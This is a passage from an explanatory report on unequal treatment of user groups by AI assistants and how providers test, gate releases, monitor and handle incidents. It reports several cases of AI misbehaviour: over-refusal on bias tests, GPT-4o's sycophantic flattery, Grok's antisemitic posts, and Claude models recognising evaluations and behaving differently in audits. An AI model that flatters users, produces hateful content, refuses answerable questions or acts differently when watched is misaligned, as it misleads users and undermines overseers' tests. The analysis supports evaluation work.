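There may have been less bias to remove than these numbers suggest. Veldanda measured the absolute difference within each pair, which includes ordinary variation between replies, but didn't compare names from the same group to measure that variation. Fairness instructions can also make models worse at recognising differences that matter, as the ones Wang and colleagues tested usually did.

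A deployer can switch models instead. In Veldanda's study, the average gap in length was 12.6 words for Llama 3.3 70B, about a sixth of Qwen's. The new model may have other gaps, so the deployer should test it on the actual task before switching.

Retraining can change more than instructions can, but it may introduce new harms. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise when a question calls for treating groups differently. They gave a larger model 4,800 questions with the correct answers, had it write explanations for the answers, and trained the smaller models on those explanations. Over the whole process, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 39.0% to 68.8%. Nearly all the gain came from questions where groups should be treated the same, on which accuracy rose from 11.3% to 72.6%.

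The training also made some explanations worse, which Pan and colleagues call harm drift. One example concerned whether a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic when it hires a director of religious education, which it may. Before training, the model wrongly but harmlessly replied that only qualifications should matter. After training, it gave the right answer but added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. A toxicity classifier and a language-model grader together found 435 such cases in 1,624 test questions. An evaluator who checked only the answers would have missed them.

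Pan and colleagues then had the larger model write safer explanations for these cases and retrained the smaller model. The number of cases fell to 119, with no loss of accuracy. But the repair used the test questions where they had found the problem, so the fall probably overstates how well the repair would work on new questions. Better evidence comes from 280 open-ended questions, on which the share of answers that handled group differences appropriately rose from 39.8% to 77.5%, and refusals fell from 34.3% to 3.0%.

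Trying to prevent the harm from the start worked less well. When the researchers gave the larger model stricter safety instructions for writing the explanations, initial cases of harm drift fell from 435 to 182, but accuracy on the equal-treatment questions also fell, from 71.6% to 59.6%. The retrained model had lower toxicity scores on two of four outside safety tests, but a hate-speech classifier rated it worse on two. Pan and colleagues attribute most of the worse ratings to the classifier flagging harmless mentions of groups, such as those in replies that argue against hate speech.

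The most drastic remedies are refusing a type of request and withdrawing a feature, as Google did when it stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. These make sense if the harm is severe and nothing milder works, or while the provider prepares a better remedy. When a model stops giving a kind of advice, people who can't afford another source of it lose the most.

### Does the arithmetic hide moral choices?

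Critics could object that a formula makes moral choices look like measurements. Counting each affected reply as one unit assumes that an unequal answer is harmful even when nobody loses money, which is disputed. Adding the provider's expenses to users' losses assumes that a dollar matters as much to a large company as to Maria.

This is a good reason to publish the values, say who chose them and show what happens when they change. A provider that avoids numbers still has to decide whether the harm justifies a remedy, and outsiders then have more trouble finding out what it assumed. The panel should set the severity values, because a provider that chose them could make almost any remedy look unjustified. When nobody can defend a particular value for q, reporting the threshold, such as one third for new instructions, is more honest than inventing a precise value.

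The objection about rights is harder to answer. A sum of harms and costs allows small benefits for many people to outweigh a serious wrong to a few. It also favours large groups. If women had sent 3,750 requests a month instead of 375,000, H would have been 30 units and new instructions would have saved only 12, so the provider would have left the gap alone even though each woman received the same unequal treatment.

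A provider can deal with much of this by setting limits before doing any arithmetic. It might rule out unlawful discrimination and replies that put people in physical danger, whatever preventing them requires, and set a maximum gap for every group regardless of its size. It would then use the formula only to choose between remedies that respect those limits. Employment law has similar limits, since an employer can't defend an unlawful hiring test merely by showing that it saved more money than the rejected applicants lost.

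Limits can also conflict. A block on dangerous cooking advice might protect some blind users and deny others the help they need to cook independently. Both groups could reasonably claim a right, and no value of H would settle which claim should take priority. The board would have to decide, preferably after hearing from blind people who cook, and explain its reasons in words.

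## Building the assessment into release decisions

The best time to correct a disparity is usually before launch, when nobody has relied on the answers yet. A provider therefore needs a release gate, meaning a test result or review that can stop or delay a launch. OpenAI and Anthropic already test new models for some disparities and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. But in the bias sections of these cards, the companies don't say what result would have stopped or delayed a launch.

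### OpenAI's test with names

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI has since released newer ones. The card's fairness test comes from the name study by Eloundou and colleagues. A user opens the conversation with a typically male or female name, such as Brian or Ashley, the model greets them back, and the user makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o then checks whether the answers to men's and women's names differ in a harmfully stereotyped way.

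OpenAI chose more than 600 prompts to which GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, had often given biased answers. It considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, so it divides a model's rate of biased answers by ten to estimate the rate in normal use. A model with a rate of 3% on these prompts would get a published score of 0.3%.

Hard prompts are a sensible choice for a small test. Eloundou and colleagues found net stereotype rates below 0.1% in random chats, and at that rate 600 ordinary prompts would probably produce no more than one stereotyped pair. Dividing by ten is more doubtful, because it assumes that a new model has trouble with the same requests as GPT-4o mini. A new model could have a rate of only 1% on the hard prompts but have become worse at pay advice and other tasks they don't cover. Its published score would then be 0.1%, even if its true rate in ordinary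 use were 0.5%.

The test also compares only male and female names, so it can't reveal a racial gap. It includes the name only in the user's first message, although stereotype rates can depend on how the model receives the name.

### Why biology has thresholds and fairness doesn't

The fairness section gives no pass mark, but elsewhere in the same card OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its biology tests. In one, models answer 350 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Among 36 human experts, the one at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, so OpenAI set the threshold at 31%. Sol scored 55.5%. On a second test, about errors in laboratory protocols, the threshold was 54% and Sol scored 43.5%. Because results exceeded the threshold on three of four such tests, OpenAI treated all three models as highly capable in biology and added safeguards.

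These thresholds determine when the company has to take more precautions, not whether a model may launch. A fairness threshold could work the same way by triggering a closer review.

It would be harder to choose the limit on unequal outputs. A virologist's test score is a natural reference point for a model's dangerous knowledge, but few people would accept a gap in a model's pay advice just because human careers advisers have a similar one. The limit has to come from an estimate of the harm, so the people who rate severity should help set it.

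### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic reports on three tests: political even-handedness, BBQ and election misuse. It published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 in June and a card for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. Most people use Mythos 5.1 as Fable 5.1, the same model with more safeguards. The table shows the election results and the BBQ results for ambiguous and informative contexts. All the results come from models running without the standard instructions for Anthropic's own chatbot.

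| | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ accuracy, informative contexts | 88.1% | 72.4% | 89.9% |
| BBQ accuracy, ambiguous contexts | 97.5% | 98.6% | 100% |
| BBQ bias score, informative contexts | −0.67% | 1.93% | −0.91% |
| BBQ bias score, ambiguous contexts | 1.41% | 0.52% | 0.03% |
| Safe replies to harmful election requests | 100% | 100% | 99.67% |
| Refusals of harmless election requests | 0% | 0% | 0% |

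Sonnet 5 got more than a quarter of the informative questions wrong, and its accuracy was almost 16 points lower than its predecessor's. Someone who read only the bias scores would miss this, because all three models' scores are nearly perfect. Anthropic explains that nearly all of the difference in accuracy came from Sonnet 5 answering "cannot be determined" when the text did contain the answer. It did this slightly more often when the right answer contradicted a stereotype. For example, if a passage described a young man struggling to remember something and an older man helping him, Sonnet 5 was a little less likely to name the young man as the forgetful one than to name the older man when the roles were reversed.

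This explanation is useful, but Anthropic doesn't say how large a drop in accuracy it would have accepted. A rule requiring written justification for any drop of more than, say, five points would have made the company answer that question before launch.

The election test has 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. It measures whether a model helps with misconduct such as deceiving voters, not whether it gives voters correct information. It therefore couldn't have found the gap between English and Spanish answers that de la Fuente and colleagues reported. Even if a model makes no mistakes on 300 prompts, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%.

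Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in late September, reports similar results. The model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5, and its election results were slightly lower but within the margin of error.

None of these three tests would detect an assistant giving Maria a lower salary figure than Mark. OpenAI's test might, if its prompts include pay advice and GPT-4o rates the difference as large enough to count.

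### Paired prompts about politics

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says the political test aims for equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis in the treatment of opposing views. Fortune (2025) reported that the company publicised this work while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". Political pressure may therefore influence which disparities companies measure, and they face less pressure over salary advice.

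The test contains 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. A pair might consist of a request for a persuasive essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and a request for one against it. A Claude model grades the two answers on whether they engage with the prompts equally well, whether they acknowledge other views, and whether the tested model refused.

In a name test, Maria and Mark should get the same answer, so any consistent difference is suspicious. Two essays on opposite sides of a debate have to differ, so the grader must decide whether they are equally good. On a question of values, both sides can reasonably expect the same effort, but if one side's case depends on a false claim, a model may have to treat the two requests differently to stay accurate.

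In September, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. Those scores would mean about 23 uneven pairs out of 1,350, down from about 69. Most of the improvement came from requests for humorous stories with a political message and for attempts to persuade the user. Refusals also fell, from 5.1% to 2.1%.

The score doesn't show which side the uneven pairs favoured. If 12 of the 23 favoured the left and 11 the right, the unevenness could easily be due to chance. If all 23 favoured the same side, chance would be a very poor explanation, but the score would be 98.3% in either case. A provider could solve this by also publishing a net rate, as Eloundou and colleagues did for gender stereotypes.

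Instructions can also affect the scores. The scores for Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 come from tests without added instructions, but Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 with its chatbot's standard instructions, which tell the model to be even-handed. With those instructions, Sonnet 5 scored within about one point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and refused 4.7% of the prompts. Companies that build their own products on Sonnet 5 don't get these instructions automatically. Anthropic recommends adding them or something similar, but companies should still test their own versions.

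### Can a model judge political balance?

One objection to this method is that Claude grades Claude's answers. A model may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, and if its training gave it a political slant, it may rate slanted answers as balanced.

The first published results don't suggest that the Claude grader crudely favours Claude models. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, the grader gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and xAI's Grok 4 96%, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.1 (95%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%). GPT-5 received 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. These models are now old, and the results can't rule out a slant that the grader shares with all of them.

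Anthropic also had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, so the graders disagreed at least partly about what even-handedness means. If one user asks for an essay against immigration and gets a polite summary of the debate, while another asks for an essay in favour and gets it, most people would probably side with Claude's stricter reading. A second grader helps find such disputes, which people then have to settle.

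Outsiders can also repeat the test with their own prompts. After Anthropic announced in October that three newer Claude models had scored 99%, The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, ran 36 of its own prompt pairs through two of them (*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It*, 2026). A grader from another company judged 34 to 36 of the pairs even-handed. This result is reassuring, but the sample is too small to check the 99% figure, since even a perfect result on 36 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

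### When good metrics overruled the testers

OpenAI learned in 2025 that a launch can go wrong even when all the measurements look good. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI described its decision to release a sycophantic model update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had done well on the company's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users try the new version while others keep the old one. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had no measurements to support their doubts and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. It also suspected that a new training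 signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was part of the cause, because users may reward agreement.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised a trial phase for volunteers, more weight for hands-on testing, and sycophancy tests before deployment. It named hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as examples of blocking problems. It didn't mention unequal treatment, though the list wasn't meant to be complete.

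This is one case, described by the company that made the mistake. But user ratings would be an even worse guide to a disparity than they were to sycophancy. Anyone who used ChatGPT could see its flattery, and people soon complained. Maria and Mark might both give their salary advice a thumbs-up, because neither sees the other's answer. If a tester notices that the assistant seems to expect less of women, the company should build a test for it before launch instead of relying on user satisfaction.

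### A release gate for Maria's assistant

The provider should first choose tests according to how people are likely to use the model. It could divide past requests into tasks, as Eloundou and colleagues did, and give priority to those that are common or could do serious harm. For a general assistant, these would include advice on pay, investments and health, voting information in several languages, and practical help for disabled users. Each set of tests should also include requests for which equal answers would be wrong, to check that a correction doesn't make the answers to those requests worse.

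The provider should set its limits before it sees any results. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint about Anthropic's biology tests in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreeing that Claude Mythos 5.2 didn't cross the company's higher threshold but asking what result would have. If nobody knows that in advance, a company can call each small deterioration acceptable and never have to act.

Suppose the provider allows the average figures for women and men in the same job to differ by at most $800, or 1% of an $80,000 salary. It tests each request with both a woman's name and a man's name, and the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of $6,000. The table compares this limit with a simpler rule that passes any model without a statistically significant gap.

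| Pairs tested | Women's average is lower by | 95% interval | "No significant gap" rule | $800 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $500 | −$680 to $1,680 | passes | unclear, test more |
| 10,000 | $500 | $380 to $620 | fails | passes |
| 10,000 | $1,200 | $1,080 to $1,320 | fails | fails |

The simpler rule gives providers a reason to test less. Under it, a provider may launch a model with a $500 gap after testing 100 pairs but not after testing 10,000. With the $800 limit, the model passes only if the whole interval lies within it, so a provider that wants to launch has a reason to collect enough data.

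The limit is open to dispute. A woman whose salary was $800 lower would lose about $9,200 over ten years if she got 3% annual raises, so a panel might reasonably ask for a stricter limit. But it should do so before the test, when nobody knows which model the change would help.

The provider also needs to compare the new model with the previous one. If the gap grew from $100 to $700, the new model passes, but someone should find out what went wrong. The comparison can't replace the fixed limit, because ten releases that each added $100 would add $1,000 in total, even though none would look much worse than the one before.

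Both models should take the same version of the test. After Anthropic updated its BBQ software, Mythos 5's accuracy on informative contexts changed from 84.5% to 84.1%, although the model was the same. A difference of a few tenths of a point between two system cards may therefore come from the software rather than the models.

People should then read the cases that the graders flagged, along with a random sample of those they didn't. The random sample matters because automatic tools can miss nearly all the failures, as the standard filters did with harmful answers about disability in DisaBench. Reading the answers also shows what kind of failure caused a low score. Sonnet 5's low accuracy on BBQ came from refusing to pick anyone, which calls for a different repair than picking the wrong person would.

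One named person should make the decision, preferably someone whose pay doesn't depend on launching on time. Anthropic already has a Responsible Scaling Officer who makes the final judgement on how a new model affects the company's assessment of catastrophic risk. A fairness officer with similar authority could block a launch or accept a disparity, and colleagues would know whom to ask about the decision.

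If the officer accepts a disparity above the limit, they should write down its size, who it is likely to disadvantage, why the launch is still justified, and when the company will test again. OpenAI gave a brief justification of this kind for a different problem. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of replies, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5, and accepted this because the rate was low and met its "safety bar". It didn't say what that bar was, so readers can't judge how close the model came to missing it.

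Finally, the provider can release the model to a small share of users. If the earlier estimate of 3,000 affected replies a month is right, a release to 1% of users would reduce that number to about 30. But it would also yield only about 3,750 requests for pay advice from women each month, and even a paired test would need about 14,000 pairs to have a good chance of confirming a gap of 0.8 percentage points. A limited release therefore can't replace testing before launch. It is better at revealing conspicuous failures that nobody thought to test for, such as Gemini's historical pictures.

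### The case against fixed limits

Critics of fixed limits can point out that companies will learn to pass the test without solving the problem. An assistant that refuses to name a salary figure shows no gap between women and men, but it also gives no advice. The provider should therefore set limits on refusals and evasive answers too.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that it recognised tests. In 43% of the transcripts, a grader judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The audits covered safety more generally, not unequal treatment. As cheema notes, Anthropic published little about how the awareness changed the model's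 behaviour, so the figure doesn't show whether the test results overstated how well the model behaves.

More realistic tests would help. Before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and checked the new replies for disallowed content. When it tried the method on a model already in use, the predicted rates of disallowed content were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. OpenAI found hardly any signs of the model reasoning about how it would be graded in these simulations, but significantly more in some of its other tests. A provider could rerun real requests for pay advice in the same way, changing only the names.

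Another objection is that once every model scores close to 100% on a test, a limit no longer separates good models from bad ones. OpenAI replaced some of its older content tests for this reason. The provider should then write harder tests and keep some of the questions secret so that developers can't train on them. Old tests are still worth running because they can show that a model has gotten worse. BBQ dates from 2021, and it still revealed the fall in Sonnet 5's accuracy.

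Under a strict gate, a problem in one task could also delay a model that is better for almost everyone. The provider can sometimes avoid this by launching the model for other tasks only. If a new model failed only on pay advice, its provider could send those requests to the previous model until it fixed the problem, provided that the previous model met the limit. Anthropic already does something similar with some requests that its safety filters block in Fable 5.1, which the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

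The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can set a limit for a use they haven't foreseen. A recruitment firm might take an assistant approved for negotiation coaching and use it to decide what to offer each applicant. The provider should therefore name the uses and languages it tested when it approves a model, and a deployer who goes beyond them should run its own assessment before release. Consumers can ask a model anything, so for consumer use the provider can only treat each launch decision as provisional and reopen it when people start using the model in a new way.

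## Monitoring and incident response after release

A provider can reopen a launch decision only if it notices that something has gone wrong. Most assistants don't ask users for their race or sex, so providers usually can't compare answers between these groups directly. Collecting this information would also be risky, because a leaked list of users' race, religion or sexuality could put people in danger. A provider can monitor for unequal answers in four other ways, but each misses some cases.

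### Looking for disparities without demographic records

The most direct method is to repeat the name test every week on a new sample of real requests for pay advice. The provider doesn't need to know who wrote them. Eloundou and colleagues suggest using their method for this kind of monitoring.

A replay shows how a user's name changes the model's replies, but the model often doesn't have the name. In 2024, ChatGPT had access to it in about 15% of chats. At that rate, a provider that applied the measured gap to all its traffic would overstate the number of affected replies almost sevenfold. Replays also miss whatever the original name test missed, such as the effects of differences in how people write.

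The provider can also study summaries of conversations without reading the chats themselves. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that lets Anthropic's analysts do this. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The software groups similar summaries, a model describes each group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial chats, Clio identified the correct broad topic 94% of the time.

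A provider could use Clio to check whether its assistant refuses questions about voting more often in Spanish than in English. Clio can also reveal problems nobody was looking for. Anthropic found that its safety filters often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and job applications, perhaps because these contain so much personal information.

But Clio can't compare Maria with Mark, because it is designed to remove the details that distinguish them. It also drops small groups of conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of too small a group. If blind users asking for cooking advice wrote ten of the 100,000 chats, analysts would probably never see them as a group. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio can't prove that a pattern is absent or show what people do after a chat.

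Complaints can fill some of these gaps. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people report bad experiences with a particular AI system to an organisation that looks for patterns, much as US health agencies do with vaccine side effects. Social media already exposes some failures, but mostly those that are funny or outrageous enough to spread.

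Some groups complain more readily than others, which makes patterns in complaints hard to interpret. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how an organisation can still use complaints to put a lower bound on a group's risk of harm. Let β be the group's share of complaints divided by its share of users, and let b be the highest plausible value for how readily the group reports harm, relative to the average user. The group's risk of harm is then at least β/b times the average.

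Suppose Spanish speakers make up 10% of users but send 17.5% of the complaints about voting information, so β is 1.75. If they complain at most 25% more readily than average, their risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4 times the average. If they complain only half as readily, perhaps because the form is in English, their risk is 3.5 times the average. At that reporting rate, their risk would be twice the average even if they sent only 10% of the complaints.

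For sex or race, the complaint form would need an optional question, and the provider would need to estimate its users' demographics, for example from an anonymous survey. Complaints are also least useful for disparities that users can't see, like Maria's.

Deployers can sometimes see what happens to users after the model answers. A recruitment firm that offers an AI negotiation coach could compare the salaries its female and male clients obtain, and send the provider only aggregate figures. But salaries depend on much besides the coach, so the model might not be the cause of a gap. A small firm would also have too few clients to detect a small effect, and nobody collects such data on people who use an assistant at home.

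### Why weekly tests need stricter statistics

Suppose the provider runs a new name test every week and raises an alarm whenever the result is significant at the 5% level. If names have no effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%, and the provider should expect two or three. After investigating several of these, its staff may take a real alarm less seriously.

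Each test also has to be large enough. With the rates from the earlier example, in which 3.0% of pairs go against the woman and 2.2% against the man, the number of pairs needed to detect the net rate of 0.8 points is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.030 + 0.022 − 0.008²] / 0.008² ≈ 6,400

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size (80% power). If the provider used the Bonferroni correction for 52 tests, it would need about 14,000 pairs every week.

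An ordinary test isn't valid if the team adds each week's pairs to the earlier ones and stops as soon as the total becomes significant. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) explains that every extra look at the data is another chance for a false alarm, and recommends sequential tests, which remain valid however often someone looks.

The monitoring method works like a series of bets. A sceptic starts with $1 and stakes 15% of her money on each pair of answers that differ. Her money grows by 15% if the woman got the lower figure and shrinks by 15% if the man did. If names have no effect, the bets are fair, and the chance that she ever reaches $40 is at most one in 40, no matter how long she plays. A second sceptic also starts with $1 and bets in the opposite direction. If the provider raises an alarm when either sceptic reaches $40, the total chance of a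 false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring runs.

With 2,000 pairs a week, the assistant in the example would typically produce 60 pairs that go against the woman and 44 that go against the man. The sceptic's dollar would grow like this:

| Pairs tested so far | Sceptic's money | Alarm at $40? |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $3.44 | no |
| 4,000 | $11.82 | no |
| 6,000 | $40.64 | yes |

Chugg and colleagues' method takes about as many pairs as a single conventional test, but the provider can check the result at any time. Larger gaps would be detected sooner, though the timing also depends on luck and on the stake, which the method adjusts as results come in. The method can also ignore gaps below a chosen tolerance. It was tested on credit, census and insurance data, so a provider would still need a reliable grader to apply it to long answers.

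*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes a method that examines a deployed classifier one case at a time and tries to reach a reliable verdict with as few queries as possible. This could help outside auditors, who may have to pay for each query.

### Control charts

A control chart is better for detecting a recent change. The UK government's *LLM Bias*, a guide for teams that build on language models, recommends setting a normal range from past results and raising an alert when a measure stays outside it.

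A CUSUM ("cumulative sum") chart adds up small excesses over time. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applies it to conventional prediction models. The chart allows a gap of 10 percentage points between groups' rates of positive predictions, plus one point of slack. At each check, it adds any excess to a running total, and it raises an alarm when the total exceeds 10 points. A steady gap of 15 points adds four points per check and sets off the alarm at the third check, while a steady gap of 12 points does so at the eleventh. A monitor that checked each period separately might miss the smaller gap every time if its data were noisy.

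Narla tested the chart only on simulated changes of a fixed size, so the results don't show how quickly it would detect a real change. A CUSUM chart running on noisy data will eventually raise a false alarm, so the provider has to choose a threshold based on how often it can tolerate one.

### When an update should restart the baseline

A sequential test that has run for a long time can become slow to detect a change. If names have no effect for ten weeks, the sceptic in the example keeps losing small amounts, and her dollar typically shrinks to less than a thousandth of a cent. If an update then introduced the 0.8-point gap, she would need about 13 weeks instead of three to reach $40. Adjusting the stake would reduce this problem, but the simplest solution is to give her a new dollar whenever the model changes substantially.

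If a provider updated its assistant every two weeks and restarted the test each time, it would keep discarding evidence before there was enough to set off the alarm. Each restart would also create another chance of a false alarm. The provider should therefore restart one test after each substantial update and keep another running across all versions. Its fixed limit on the gap should stay the same when a test restarts.

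The provider can find out whether an update is substantial by comparing the two versions. Richter, He and colleagues developed a betting test for this in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024). The test can ignore differences below a set tolerance. They removed the safety training from three small open-weight models, saving ten altered versions of each, and tested whether the toxicity of the replies had changed. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time. When nothing had changed, it raised an alarm less than 5% of the time.

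A provider could score stereotypes instead of toxicity. It should set a new baseline when it replaces the grader or changes how it selects requests, since either could change the measured gap even if the assistant stays the same.

### From the first report to the final review

Once an alarm goes off or a complaint arrives, the provider needs a fixed sequence of steps and a named person in charge.

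The provider records each report of a disparity in one place, whether it comes from a user, a deployer or the provider's own monitoring. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues of how people report AI flaws, found that developers need to know the model, its version, where the user was and whether they used a website, an app or another company's product. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. For a disparity, the form should also ask for the exact request, the language, any stored memories and, if possible, the answer someone else received.

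To reproduce a reported problem, staff repeat the request many times with different names and the same settings. If they can't reproduce it, they should keep the report, because the cause may be the user's stored memories or a model version that the provider has since replaced.

**Triage.** The urgency depends on how severe the harm is and how far it has spread.

| | Few people affected | Many people affected |
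|---|---|---|
| Severe or hard to reverse | Restrict the replies that day, as with dangerous cooking advice for blind users | Restrict them immediately and alert senior staff, as with wrong voting deadlines in Spanish just before an election |
| Mild or easy to reverse | Investigate within weeks, as with a stereotype in stories in a rarely used language | Set a date for a decision within days, as with slightly different film recommendations for women and men |

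Maria's case falls between the two rows, since a low salary can be hard to make up later. The UK government guide would class her assistant as high-risk from the start because it serves the public, whereas HALF classes general-purpose chatbots as mild. The ratings differ mainly because the UK guide gives more weight to how many people a system reaches.

To contain the problem temporarily, the provider can return to an earlier version, send some requests to another model or block a narrow type of reply. It should first save the faulty version and its instructions, or it may never find the cause.

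The UK government guide recommends automatic rollback for critical applications. This works best when a tool can detect a bad answer from its text alone, as with a racial slur. The tool would not flag a suggestion of $76,000, because the problem appears only when it is compared with Mark's answer. If a conventional weekly test triggered the rollback instead, the provider would withdraw a harmless version two or three times a year.

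To find what causes a gap, engineers change one component at a time, such as the model, its instructions, the memory feature or a filter, and repeat the test after each change. If the gap disappears when they remove the user's stored memories, they may not need to retrain the model.

For a lasting repair, the provider chooses among the remedies discussed earlier and tests the result on new requests. It shouldn't apply the same correction everywhere as a precaution. In Narla's tests, adjusting decision thresholds for each group reduced the disparity in nine of 14 cases where it had been large, but increased it in three of the four where it had been very small.

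**Notice to affected people.** Since the provider in the pay example can't tell which women were affected, it can contact everyone who asked for pay advice while the problem lasted, or show them a notice the next time they open the assistant. Many recipients will have had a good answer, but someone still negotiating could change the figure they ask for. The notice should give the dates, explain the problem and offer a corrected answer.

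In its review of an incident, the provider records what triggered the alarm, how it responded, what the cause was and how it will prevent a recurrence. It adds the failed requests to its tests for new releases. A few months later, someone should check that the promised changes were made and work.

### How xAI handled Grok's antisemitic posts

Two incidents at Elon Musk's company xAI show why that last check matters. Its chatbot Grok replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, according to NPR and other outlets, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and associated Jewish surnames with hatred of white people.

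xAI apologised in a statement on 12 July. It explained that a code update late on 7 July had given Grok a set of outdated instructions. These told the chatbot not to worry about offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to be engaging. When users wrote extremist posts, Grok therefore joined in. The update was active for 16 hours.

xAI appears to have handled several steps well. By its account, staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and disabled the feature that afternoon. They found the cause by testing which instructions produced the behaviour, deleted those instructions, and then simulated the original conversations to check that the problem was gone. xAI also promised to publish the new instructions.

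xAI's explanation of the cause may be incomplete. The company blamed code separate from the underlying language model. But The Verge reported that xAI had also added a line to Grok's published instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and that xAI removed the line on 8 July. Outsiders can't determine how much each change contributed, because only xAI could run the necessary tests.

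The greatest weakness was xAI's review of an earlier incident. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised stricter reviews of such changes and a round-the-clock monitoring team. Less than two months later, another change to the instructions reached the public and stayed active for 16 hours. xAI could have tested its new safeguards in the meantime, for example by adding a harmful instruction to a private copy of Grok and measuring how long the monitoring team took to notice.

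In both cases, the posts were public and shocking, so users quickly shared them. A company that responds quickly to such episodes could still go years without noticing that its model gives unequal advice about pay.

### Reporting flaws to outsiders

Someone outside the company may discover a disparity first, as Born and colleagues did with salary advice from four companies' models. It isn't obvious where to report such a finding. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. The systems had between 7 and 53 fields to fill in, and only three accepted anonymous reports. The channels listed for Anthropic and Google covered security vulnerabilities, so unequal salary advice would probably have been out of scope. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the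 same flaw.

FLARE-AI is an open-source form with six required fields that can send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. For the salary finding, it would replace four separate reports. The form accepts every kind of flaw, but a problem counts as a flaw only if it makes it possible to violate an explicit or implicit policy. A provider that has never set a limit on unequal answers could therefore reply that a small gap violates no policy. FLARE-AI also doesn't prepare reports for regulators, and its designers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

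The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects incidents from news stories around the world. Dai and colleagues point out that these collections mostly record separate events that made the news. They can show that Grok published antisemitic posts, but not how often an assistant gives women lower salary figures.

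The OECD has published a common reporting framework with 29 fields, seven of them required, so that countries can compare incidents. Its definition of an incident includes a "series of events" that leads to a violation of human rights or a breach of laws protecting fundamental or labour rights. A disparity made up of thousands of small differences could therefore qualify. However, the framework is voluntary, and someone has to detect the pattern before reporting it.

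### Do incident laws cover slow disparities?

The table compares three laws that require companies to report AI incidents.

| Law | What companies must report | Usual deadline | Applies from | Covers a slow disparity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days | 2 December 2027 for hiring systems | Yes, if it breaches laws that protect fundamental rights |
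| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 15 days | 1 January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | No |

The EU's definition of a serious incident is the broadest. According to Freshfields, it covers cases where a high-risk system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination can fall under the last category, and the definition doesn't require the harm to be sudden.

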